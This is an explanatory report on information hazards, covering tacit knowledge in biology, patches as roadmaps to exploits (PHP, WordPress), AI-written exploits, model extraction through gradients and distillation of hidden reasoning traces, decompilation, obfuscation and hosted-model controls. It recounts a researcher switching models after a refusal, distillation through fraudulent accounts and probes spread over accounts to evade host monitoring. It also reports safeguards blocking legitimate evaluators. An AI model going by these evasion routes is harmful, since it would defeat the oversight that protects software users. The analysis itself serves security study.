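Some researchers think the tacit-knowledge barrier was always overrated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, break technical success into elements that a model can describe in words. They point to a Norwegian extremist who did difficult chemical work to build a bomb, and they report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a hazardous laboratory task. But nobody followed that guidance in a laboratory, so the model results are evidence only about the quality of the instructions.

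Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating all unwritten skill as a single obstacle. They rank skills by how long a novice needs to acquire them:

- Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without.
- Running a whole protocol, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months.
- Adapting a protocol to other equipment or conditions takes months to years.
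- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the planners had expected to be hard without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video is also an artifact that people can store and copy, and it can teach some hand skills that text cannot.

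Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners cannot tell good AI guidance from bad, and that even faultless instructions do not give them the skill to carry out the steps or adjust them. The DNA task supports the first point. The second is harder to defend for basic techniques than for the last two items on the list, which also stalled the Soviet factories.

AI is beginning to help with adaptation too. OpenAI, working with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, had GPT-5 use laboratory results to improve a protocol over several rounds of experiments. The work did not test novices.

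Automated laboratories could remove the need for manual laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. People still built and configured it, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some results. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. The people who run the laboratory still need skill, which supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new tools demand new expertise, but the person requesting an experiment no longer needs that expertise.

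If such laboratories become common, a procedure written for one of them will be closer to the lock-opening program than to a potter's recipe. More of the danger would then come from the file being available (R₁ − R₀) than from it being readable. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in simulation before running it, which catches mechanical mistakes. Turner points out that catching misuse requires a separate check of the experiment's purpose.

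### What the notes add

Two documents can describe the same design but differ greatly in how much they help a reader carry it out. No trial has compared a bare procedure with an annotated one. The nearest evidence comes from the on-screen study, where AI models helped less than usual on one long virology task. Scale AI suggests that this was because participants received a key reference paper, which would mean that a good document replaced some of the help a tutor would give.

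The history and the trials suggest that troubleshooting notes, which help beginners, are among the features likely to matter most. When a glaze blisters, a potter with only the recipe must guess what went wrong, but one who also has a list of faults and remedies can try again the next day. In the ranking by Jia and colleagues, such notes move a failure from the kind that takes years to learn to diagnose to one that takes weeks or months.

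Reasons for choices help skilled readers more. If the notes explain why the kiln must cool slowly, a potter with a different kiln can work out a new schedule. The Soviet factories had the steps but needed help adapting them. Written reasons might have saved them some of those years, but not all of them if the original scientists did not know which of their own habits mattered.

A list of tested substitutes would help a covert programme with materials, where documents otherwise help least. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, export controls work partly by forcing such a programme to combine incompatible supplies and equipment from different sources, so it has to do more research. The list would contain the results of that research.

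Evidence that a procedure has been checked also adds to the hazard. Most people in the AI group who attempted the DNA task could not tell that their plan was wrong, and a trustworthy label on a correct plan would have solved that problem. This complicates the proposal to release artifacts that people can verify. Reviewers also need the reasons for each choice to judge a design properly. They can usually do without the list of substitutes and most of the troubleshooting notes, so a developer could leave those out of a release with little loss to the review.

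## Patches and exploit code

Hazardous information is easiest to use when it concerns software. A chemical design is of little use without materials and laboratory skill, but someone who writes an attack on a web server can test it on their own copy and correct it until it works. Much of what attackers read comes from defenders, who have to publish a fix before people can install it.

### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

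A vulnerability is a software flaw that an outsider can take advantage of. An exploit is a method or program that does so, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. A researcher who announces a vulnerability publicly alerts users and attackers at the same time. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Without a deadline, a company might leave the flaw unfixed for years, because customers who don't know about it can't complain. Blaze blamed this kind of silence for the disappearance of better locks.

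In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply such a rule to flaws that Anthropic's models find. They promise to publish each report they mention within 90 plus 45 days of sending it to the affected party. Until then, they publish only a hash commitment, a short code that fixes the report's content without revealing it.

Many users get software from operating system makers, hosting companies and other distributors rather than directly from its developers. Each distributor prepares its own version, so a developer's fix may take days to become something users can install. Developers therefore often send the patch to distributors early, under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set time. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) explains that the embargo is meant to ensure everyone has fixed versions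 ready when the details become public.

An embargo with more members protects more users on the day of release, but it is also more likely to leak. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, with ten members and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, with 100.

### The fix as a description of the flaw

Anyone with the versions of a program from before and after a patch can compare them to look for the flaw, since the changes usually lie close to it. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". They add that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public and patched, because many systems still lack the patch.

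A patch does not normally come with an exploit, so anyone who wants one has to work out what was wrong with the old code, whether an outsider can reach it, and how to use the error to take control of the machine. The reconstruction cost is the time, skill and money this takes. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Michael Leland of the technology company Island, who says that the delay before a known flaw becomes a usable attack has always given defenders time to install patches, but is shrinking fast.

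In open-source projects, attackers can often read a fix before users can install it, because the developers discuss changes in public. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, on what happened after one fix went up for discussion. Within about ten minutes, a website was receiving probes for the flaw. Madhavapeddy says that probes would normally take a few days to arrive, and that a release within a week or two would be reasonable. He concluded that automated watchers were monitoring the public repositories where projects keep their code.

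This is one incident, and a probe only tests whether a site might have the flaw. Bots constantly try common weaknesses on public websites, so the timing alone does not prove that anyone had read the fix. Madhavapeddy's experiment is better evidence because it showed that a slight hint about a new flaw could be enough for his AI agents to find it. When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. This suggests that refusals by one company's model will not stop a determined attacker.

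### How fast AI systems write exploits

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment on Firefox. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox 147, and Mozilla had fixed them all in version 148. Carlini and colleagues then asked the model to write exploits for these vulnerabilities, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

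These figures count attempts, not separate flaws, so many of the 181 exploits may use the same few flaws. They also cover only the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and an attacker would usually need further exploits to reach the rest of the computer. The models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the experiment measured how well they write exploits, not how well they read patches.

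A test on Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, more closely resembles an attacker's situation. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and, for each, tried to write a program that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded, without human help after the initial request. The model may have read about some of the flaws in training, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

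The model also reduced the skill a person needs to produce an exploit. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to find ways to take over a computer remotely, and the next morning it had produced a complete, working exploit. The laboratory novices of 2025 got no comparable help, perhaps because a model can test an exploit by running it but could not run their experiments.

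Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks than about its skill at finding flaws. Many computer defences work by making that process tedious, but a model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing.

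Criminals and state-backed groups are automating this work too. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) covers a November report by Google's threat researchers, who saw attackers run several AI agents together to speed up break-ins. One such system turned flaws into exploits by itself in real attacks, though this does not establish how many attackers use such systems.

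An earlier case, in July 2026, involved the website software WordPress. A researcher used an AI model to find a way to take over WordPress sites. According to the security company Securonix, this took just over ten hours of computing and cost roughly $25. WordPress released emergency fixes on 17 July, and over the following weekend two teams independently rebuilt the full attack. Other people used AI to compare the old and new versions, and exploit code appeared on GitHub before most administrators had installed the patch. Decoy sites run by another security firm, watchTowr, recorded tens of thousands of attempted attacks. In more than 100 cases, the attackers created administrator accounts for themselves. These companies sell protection against such attacks and have a reason to stress the danger, but the order of events would be hard to explain if patches were still difficult to read.

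### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used on about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) announced patches on 21 October for two critical flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The press called the pair php2shell.

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes why they did not fix it. Each possible fix could have broken existing programs, allowed other attacks, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. Nobody knew how to take over a server through the flaw, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

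In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), a security engineer at the PHP Foundation recalls that the firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, asked for an urgent meeting and already had a small exploit running. Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, and because the exploit worked, fixing them became the security team's top priority. OpenAI and two other security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. Since several groups had found the flaws independently, attackers probably could too, so keeping them secret was safe only for a limited time.

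The fix took ten weeks, and close to 100 vendors took part in the embargo, which held until the final days. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which distributes ready-built software, that something was coming in PHP. This narrowed the search from all software to one project. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says his staff found the same issue that night, using their own tools and a leading AI model with a basic request to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP.

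Amazon recorded an attempted exploit the next day but could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Rumours reached social media on Monday. One forum user broke the news embargo without knowing it existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also accidentally published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies circulated, and the PHP Foundation believes that they sped up other people's attempts to write exploits. The foundation brought the release forward by a day but could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

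Chainguard published fixed versions at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time of 14:00. The foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

Lorenc defended the decision by saying that the flaw was easy to find, much was already public, and other companies had confirmed attacks in the wild. He says the rules of coordinated disclosure allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, replied that people had only been probing and trying to exploit the flaw, and that nobody had confirmed a successful exploit. Barnes sides with Adermann because someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

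Barnes's point holds for ordinary probing. It is less convincing if attackers have already heard which project to search, and if Lorenc is right that his staff found the flaw in one evening. The foundation had also decided that the leak justified moving the date. But Chainguard could protect only people who used its versions, and its release gave attackers a file to study while everyone else remained exposed. Releasing six hours early was justified only if working exploits were already circulating, and the PHP security team had found none by the official release.

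*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attacks began shortly after that release. Few break-ins succeeded at first, although *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a start-up owner who said that hackers had stolen source code and leaked legal documents. The Internet Archive and some government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took their websites offline as a precaution, and Wikipedia shut down some services until it could install the patch.

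### What two weeks of delay are worth

A simple calculation shows how much protection a slow attacker gives. Suppose 100,000 systems have a flaw when its patch appears, and the share still unpatched after *t* days is e^(−*t*/14). Half of the owners then install the patch within ten days, and 37% have still not done so after 14. If a working exploit is ready after *T* days, the total exposure from then on, counted in system-days (one unpatched system for one day), is

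*E*(*T*) = 100,000 × ∫ e^(−*t*/14) d*t* = 1,400,000 × e^(−*T*/14),

where the integral runs from *T* to infinity. An exploit that is ready after 14 days leaves about 515,000 system-days of exposure. One that is ready after ten minutes leaves about 1.4 million, or 2.7 times as many.

Owners could make up for the lost delay by patching faster. If the 14 in the formula is replaced by a smaller number *τ*, an immediate exploit leaves 100,000 × *τ* system-days, so *τ* has to fall to about five days to get back to 515,000.

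| Patching speed (*τ*) | Exploit ready after 14 days | Exploit ready after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 515,000 system-days | 1,399,000 system-days |
| 5 days | 30,000 system-days | 499,000 system-days |
| 1 day | Less than 1 system-day | 99,000 system-days |

An exploit that works before the patch exists is worse, because nobody can install the patch yet. In this example, each day that the exploit precedes the patch adds 100,000 system-days. If the attempt that Amazon recorded four days before the PHP release had been a working exploit, it would have added 400,000 system-days, nearly the total caused by an attacker who takes 14 days.

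System-days of exposure do not directly measure break-ins. Some attackers scan the whole internet at once, and the number of systems unpatched at that moment then matters more. In the example, about 37,000 systems are still unpatched after 14 days and almost all 100,000 after ten minutes, so the ratio is again 2.7.

The least realistic assumption is that everyone patches in the end. Greig reports that researchers at the security company Cisco Talos suggested about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never be patched. If half of the 100,000 systems in the example stayed unpatched, they would add about 18 million system-days in a year. The difference between a fast and a slow exploit would then be comparatively small, because even a slow attacker would find tens of thousands of unpatched systems.

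### Whether published exploit code adds attacks

Researchers sometimes publish exploit code, usually once a patch is out. Critics say this arms people who could not have written the code, and supporters reply that capable attackers will work it out from the patch anyway. Both could be right about different attackers, and publishing should make less difference as exploits become easier to reconstruct from patches.

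Adobe published a patch for a flaw in the online-shop software Magento on 9 September 2025. Someone released exploit code for the flaw on 22 October, and the internet company Akamai then saw a dramatic increase in attacks. Attackers had already had 43 days to study the patch, so the exploit code seems to have given many of them something they had not worked out for themselves.

Attacks on the web-hosting software cPanel provide weaker evidence. MacDonald's *Field Notes* tracks attacks on a flaw in the software during April 2026. Attackers quietly probed the flaw for seventeen days before the maker disclosed it, and attacks surged for 72 hours after exploit code became public. But the disclosure and the code came within a few days of each other, so it is hard to tell which caused the surge. The early probing also indicates that some attackers knew about the flaw before there was a patch to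 read.

Cases like these can mislead because people write exploit code mostly for severe, widespread flaws, which attract attacks whether or not anyone publishes code. A fair test would compare flaws of similar severity in equally common software, some with published exploits and some without, and track the attacks on each from the day of the patch. It would also have to account for exploits that attackers trade privately, since some attackers may already have an exploit before it is published.

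The WordPress case suggests that the answer is changing. The published exploits came from people who had used AI to read the patch, so withholding the original researcher's code would have delayed attackers by a weekend at most. The patch already contained most of the hazard, and readable exploit code added little for anyone with a good AI model. Such code may still help attackers who have no such model or can't use one well, or who target flaws like the PHP ones, which Wiz said took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps" to exploit.

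### What defenders can do, and what it costs

If exploits follow patches within hours, a project can shorten the time between writing a fix and releasing it. This leaves less time for testing, and a hasty change was risky for the PHP developers because the flawed code handled nearly every request. It also demands more of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something worth looking at, so he couldn't ignore them. According to Willison, official reference numbers for new flaws now took three or four weeks instead of two or three days, and Craig-Wood was publishing fixes without them.

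Checking reports is also a bottleneck. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview, partly because Anthropic had people confirm the most severe reports before sending them, to avoid flooding maintainers. Dropping that step would get reports out sooner, but maintainers would have to weed out the false alarms themselves.

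Projects can also write fixes in private and publish them only with the finished release. This removes the gap that Madhavapeddy observed, in which attackers could read a fix that users could not yet install. But fewer people review the change, so a mistake is more likely to reach users. Secrecy also depends on everyone who knows about the fix keeping quiet, and the PHP embargo failed because of a hint, a video and an early release by a member. Some projects might close their source code, but anyone who receives the finished program can still compare the old and new files.

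Automatic updates reduce the larger term in the calculation. Cutting *τ* from 14 days to one reduces the exposure to an immediate exploit from 1.4 million system-days to about 100,000, which is less than the exposure to a slow attacker at the old patching speed. WordPress forced its July fixes onto sites automatically. Pixee (2026), which sells code-repair tools, gives an estimate of more than 500 million WordPress sites. But site owners can't test a forced update before it arrives. A faulty one can break many sites on the same day, and anyone who gains control of the update system can change all of them. These risks are probably worth taking for an emergency fix to a small program, but harder to accept for a language that other people have used to build their own software.

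This remedy could not be used on the same scale for PHP, because many different organisations package and install it. A browser can fetch an update from its maker, but many PHP users depend on a hosting company or distributor for updates. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether it had arrived.

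Some website owners had no patch to install, because the PHP developers fixed only versions from 8.2 onwards. VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious files, counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. The flaws had existed for decades, so many of these older versions probably contained them. Owners of the affected sites had to go offline or move to a newer version, which may mean rewriting parts of the site. Until they did, the published fix could help only their attackers.

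## What opaque files and hosted models hide

PHP is open source, so its developers had to publish their fix in readable form. The developer of an AI-written program can usually choose between publishing the source code, publishing an opaque file, and keeping the program on their own servers as a hosted service that answers queries. An opaque file might be a compiled program, which has already been translated into a processor's numeric instructions, or the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers set by its training. The extra risk from legibility depends on how much an opaque file or hosted service would hide.

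| | Readable source | Opaque file | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user can do | Run it, change it, build it into other programs | Run it without limit; retrain it, if it is a network | Whatever the host allows |
| What a reader can learn | The method, and often the principle | Much of the method of a compiled program, with effort; little of a network's | The answers, and any explanations that come with them |
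| Monitoring | None once people have copies | None once people have copies | The host can check and record every request |
| Withdrawal | Impossible in practice | Impossible in practice | The host can switch it off, but can't recall answers people have saved |

In the lock example, a hosted service would be a shop where customers hand over a lock and get it back unlocked. The shopkeeper can ask for proof of ownership, keep records, and close the shop. Someone who buys the sealed tool faces none of these controls.

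The protection an opaque file gives depends on its reconstruction cost. If anyone can turn the file back into readable code for a few dollars, R₁ and R₂ are almost the same, and publishing the source adds little risk.

### Copying a rule from its answers

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a secret linear rule that has 1,000 inputs:

f(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ + *b*

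The bank's website returns a score for any application. The rule has 1,001 unknowns (1,000 weights and *b*), and each score gives an outsider one equation, so recovering the rule takes 1,001 queries. An application with every input at zero gives *b*, and one more application for each input gives that input's weight.

Now suppose the bank helps customers improve their scores by listing, with each score, how much that score would change if each input rose slightly. This list is the gradient, which for a linear rule is the list of weights. A rival can therefore recover the whole rule from a single query by reading off the weights and subtracting the weighted inputs from the score to get *b*.

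Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this result to small neural networks. They studied networks with *d* inputs and one layer of *h* hidden units:

f(*x*) = *w*₁ max(*A*₁·*x*, 0) + … + *w*ₕ max(*A*ₕ·*x*, 0)

Each *A*ᵢ is a list of *d* weights, and unit *i* is off whenever *A*ᵢ·*x* is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient stays the same. When unit *i* switches, the gradient jumps by *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ or its negative, which reveals that unit's weights apart from a sign. The algorithm moves along a random line through the input space and finds each jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. It then uses more queries to determine the signs.

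Their theorem states that if no *A*ᵢ is a weighted sum of the others, the algorithm recovers an equivalent network with probability 1 − δ using O(*h* log(*h*/δ)) queries. This number grows only slightly faster than *h* and does not depend on *d*. Without gradients, an outsider needs at least on the order of *dh* queries. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has 100,100 weights. Each query supplies one number if it returns only a value, or 1,001 if it also returns the gradient. By this count, an outsider needs roughly 100,000 queries without gradients but could need as few as 100 with them.

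Milli and colleagues also trained image classifiers and then trained copies of them, with and without gradients from the originals. One query with a gradient was enough to copy a one-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, compared with 784 queries without. A copy of a larger digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients or 1,000 without. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make them clearer, made practically no difference.

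The advantage of having gradients shrank as the networks grew. For two deeper networks that classify colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of 10 rather than 100. When the copier guessed the wrong design for one of these networks, gradients helped very little. These networks are tiny by today's standards, so the experiments don't show how much gradients would speed up copying a large language model.

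Later work found similar leaks in other kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what they would have to change to be approved. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that the best possible counterfactuals make it possible to efficiently copy decision trees, which reach an answer through yes-or-no questions, and models that combine many trees. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) describes attempts to limit the leak by anonymising the explanations, which makes them less useful to the applicant. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, covers MEGEX, which uses gradient explanations to copy a model without any of its training data. Under the method's assumptions, each step in training the copy is the same as it would be if the copier had the original's weights.

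Copying a model does not always give someone know-how, however. The bank's rule is readable once recovered, because a linear rule is just a list of weights, but a copied image classifier is another network that nobody can read. In that case, the copier has used the explanations to turn a hosted service into an opaque file, which the original host can neither monitor nor withdraw.

### Hidden reasoning

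Many language models now write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers usually show users only a summary of this reasoning trace. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) describes the policies of three companies: OpenAI reserves the full trace for monitoring the model, Google's Gemini shows summaries, and Anthropic offers what it calls controlled transparency.

Developers may hide a model's reasoning trace to prevent distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, or because the trace can contain private information or their safety policies. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points out that full traces help people follow, verify and learn from a model's work, and users lose that help when the trace is hidden. A trace therefore has the same benefits and risk as other legible artifacts.

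*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reasoning traces help people copy a model. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, which shows its full reasoning. Before this training, the small model scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. It scored 21.6% after training on R1's answers alone and 43.7% after training on R1's full traces.

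They then treated R1's traces as hidden and had another model reconstruct plausible reasoning from the answers and summaries. Even when that model was much weaker than R1, the reconstructed reasoning raised the small model's score to 36.3%, a gain about half as large as the one from the real traces. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding traces does not stop people from copying a model's reasoning ability.

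Their results for GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model whose traces really are hidden, are less decisive. Training on reasoning reconstructed with the weak helper raised the small model's score to 31.6%, only about three points above its score before training. With R1 as the helper, the small model reached 43.7%, the same score it reached with R1's own traces alone. On a mathematics test the gain was modest, with a score of 76.0% compared with 72.2% from R1's traces alone. Hiding traces therefore seems to make copying less useful, at least when the copier already has a good open model to learn from.

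Some researchers are looking for ways to keep reasoning traces useful to readers without helping others copy the model. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes rewording the traces while preserving their information. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reworded traces scored 46.88 on a mathematics competition, compared with 54.17 for one trained on the originals. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) instead corrupts a few sentences that matter most to the reasoning. This also weakens the copies, but anyone who uses a trace to check an answer would be reading some sentences that the developer deliberately corrupted.

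Companies have reported large-scale copying of their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek made only about 150,000 of these exchanges but targeted Claude's reasoning steps. MiniMax made over 13 million and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts.

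Copying also matters for safety because distilled models often lose the original's safety training, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* notes. A host may train its model to refuse to write exploits, but it cannot control what a copy will write.

### Programs that people can only run

Outsiders have no copy of a hosted program to take apart, so they have to infer how it works from its behaviour. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. It gave agents the documentation for 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter, and a copy of each program that they could run but not read. Without internet access, the agents had to write a program that behaved the same way as each original.

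None of the nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. These results date from May 2026 and stronger models have come out since, so the results are a lower bound on what AI can now do. The rebuilt programs were organised very differently from the originals, often with everything in a single file. Someone who rebuilds a program from its behaviour may get the same results by a different method, and so may not learn the method the developer wanted to keep secret.

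*ChiProgramBench* (2026) sets a similar task with computer chips. Agents send signals to a circuit's pins, observe the responses, and then design an efficient circuit that does the same thing. Their average score was 24.6% when they knew only the pins' widths and names, which had been made meaningless. It rose to 30.9% when they also knew the circuit's purpose and what each pin was for. A short description of what a secret device does therefore helped somewhat, but the agents still had most of the work to do. Sixteen designs scored above 99% but still failed at least one test, so a near-perfect score did not mean the agent had fully worked out the circuit.

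More computing power helps most when it is used to explore the program. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on ProgramBench. A lead agent that used helpers only for exploration and planning did as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost. Cheap models worked well as explorers but made the result worse when they wrote the code. If the program is a hosted service, the host can observe the copier's most valuable step, since every probe arrives as a request. The copier can make the probes harder to notice by spreading them over many accounts, as the laboratories that Anthropic accused had done.

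### Reading compiled software

Anyone who has a compiled program can study its instructions as well as run it. Compilation removes most of what a human reader relies on, including variable names and the way the programmer organised the data. It may also rearrange the logic to make the program faster. Many source programs produce the same compiled file, so no tool is certain to recover the original. Traditional decompilers produce a rough translation that stays close to the instructions but is hard to read. Language models can turn this into clear code with sensible names, but they sometimes change what the code does without a visible sign of error.

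In *SoK*, a survey of this work, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often the recovered code behaves like the original. In one experiment, they tested a freely available model with 31 billion parameters on short C functions. The recovered code gave the right outputs 47% of the time, and 59% after the model retried using the compiler's error messages. For five other languages, first attempts succeeded 1% to 13% of the time. Removing names from the compiled files mostly made the results harder to read and did little to stop the best methods.

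These figures probably understate what the strongest models can do, since Kohli and colleagues found that larger models did better. But they may also be too high, because the C functions came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. *Recompilation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 91 of 104 standard system tools compiled again from repaired code and passed a set of tests, but the source code of those tools is also public, so models may have seen it in training too.

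A reader who wants the method may not need working code. For C++ and Rust, more than 80% of the recovered functions compiled but failed because they declared their inputs or outputs wrongly, so the testing program could not call them. A person could still have read the logic in some of these. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a program's compiled file and source code that the model had reconstructed from it. They told the model to check its conclusions against the file, so the reconstructed code only had to be good enough to suggest where to look. The model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that let the researchers take full control of smartphones.

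Compiling a program used to protect its method mainly because a specialist needed a long time to read the compiled code. AI weakens this protection, as it does other defences that rely on tedium, so R₂ − R₁ is shrinking for compiled programs. A developer who releases a dangerous program in compiled form to hide its method gains less secrecy than before, while people who want to check the program still have to do without the source.

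Neural network weights are different because they contain no source code to recover. The researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters had full access to its network but extracted only a few concepts. Weights therefore still hide how a network works fairly well, although anyone who has them can use all of the network's abilities.

### Scrambling a program on purpose

A developer can also try to make a program unreadable, which is called obfuscation. Ordinary obfuscation tools change the names in the code and scramble the order of its steps. This can defeat a traditional decompiler, but it only makes the program harder to reconstruct. Cryptographers have asked whether a stronger guarantee is possible.

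An ideal scrambled file would reveal only what people could learn by querying the program on someone else's server. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their core argument uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, α and β. The first outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. The second takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

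Someone who can only send queries will almost never guess α, so they can't tell the first program from one that always outputs 0. But anyone with both files can give the first to the second as input and see a 1. This works no matter how scrambled the files are, because a scrambled program still has to run. Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one that no method can protect in the ideal sense.

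The proof rules out a universal method, but some particular programs can still be protected. A program that only checks a password, for example, can store a scrambled version of the password and compare scrambled guesses against it. No similar protection is known for most useful programs.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that when two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell in a feasible amount of time which of them a scrambled version came from. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate method in 2013, and in 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai based one on assumptions that cryptographers had already studied widely. The known methods are still far too slow for ordinary software.

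Even a fast version of this obfuscation would protect less than its name suggests. Obfuscating a lock-opening program is guaranteed to hide the weakness in the lock only if someone could write a second program, with the same size and outputs, from which nobody could work out the weakness. Nobody could then tell an obfuscated copy of the first program from an obfuscated copy of the second, so neither copy would reveal the weakness. A burglar could also record the program opening the lock, because obfuscation hides how a program computes its outputs but not the outputs themselves. A developer who only wants to convince others that a method exists doesn't have to release a program and could, for example, use a zero-knowledge proof instead.

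### A permanent file or a model with an off switch

A published program does one thing, but nobody can take it back. A hosted model can write many such programs on request, but the host can refuse requests, keep records and shut the model down.

Anthropic used all three controls with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Separate AI systems check each request, and if they flag it as involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a less capable model answers instead. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It later suspended access to the model, then restored it. The suspension stopped new requests, but programs that customers had already saved kept working.

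These controls hinder honest users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On ProgramBench this happened every time. The controls are also imperfect. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

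A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that 50 people would misuse a published program. Suppose also that a hosted model receives 10,000 equally dangerous requests a year, each from a different person, and blocks a share *c* of them. The number of people who get what they asked for reaches 50 after

*t* = 50 / (10,000 × (1 − *c*)) years.

If the host blocks 99.9% of the requests, this takes five years. At 99.5% it takes one year, and at 95% just over five weeks. A host that notices the misuse early can also stop it before then, but the program's publisher cannot.

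The formula counts every misuse equally, which overstates the relative harm of the published program. All 50 people who misuse it have the same method, so one fix may stop them all, whereas the hosted model could give 50 people 50 different methods. If any of those people publishes their method, it becomes a permanent public artifact anyway.

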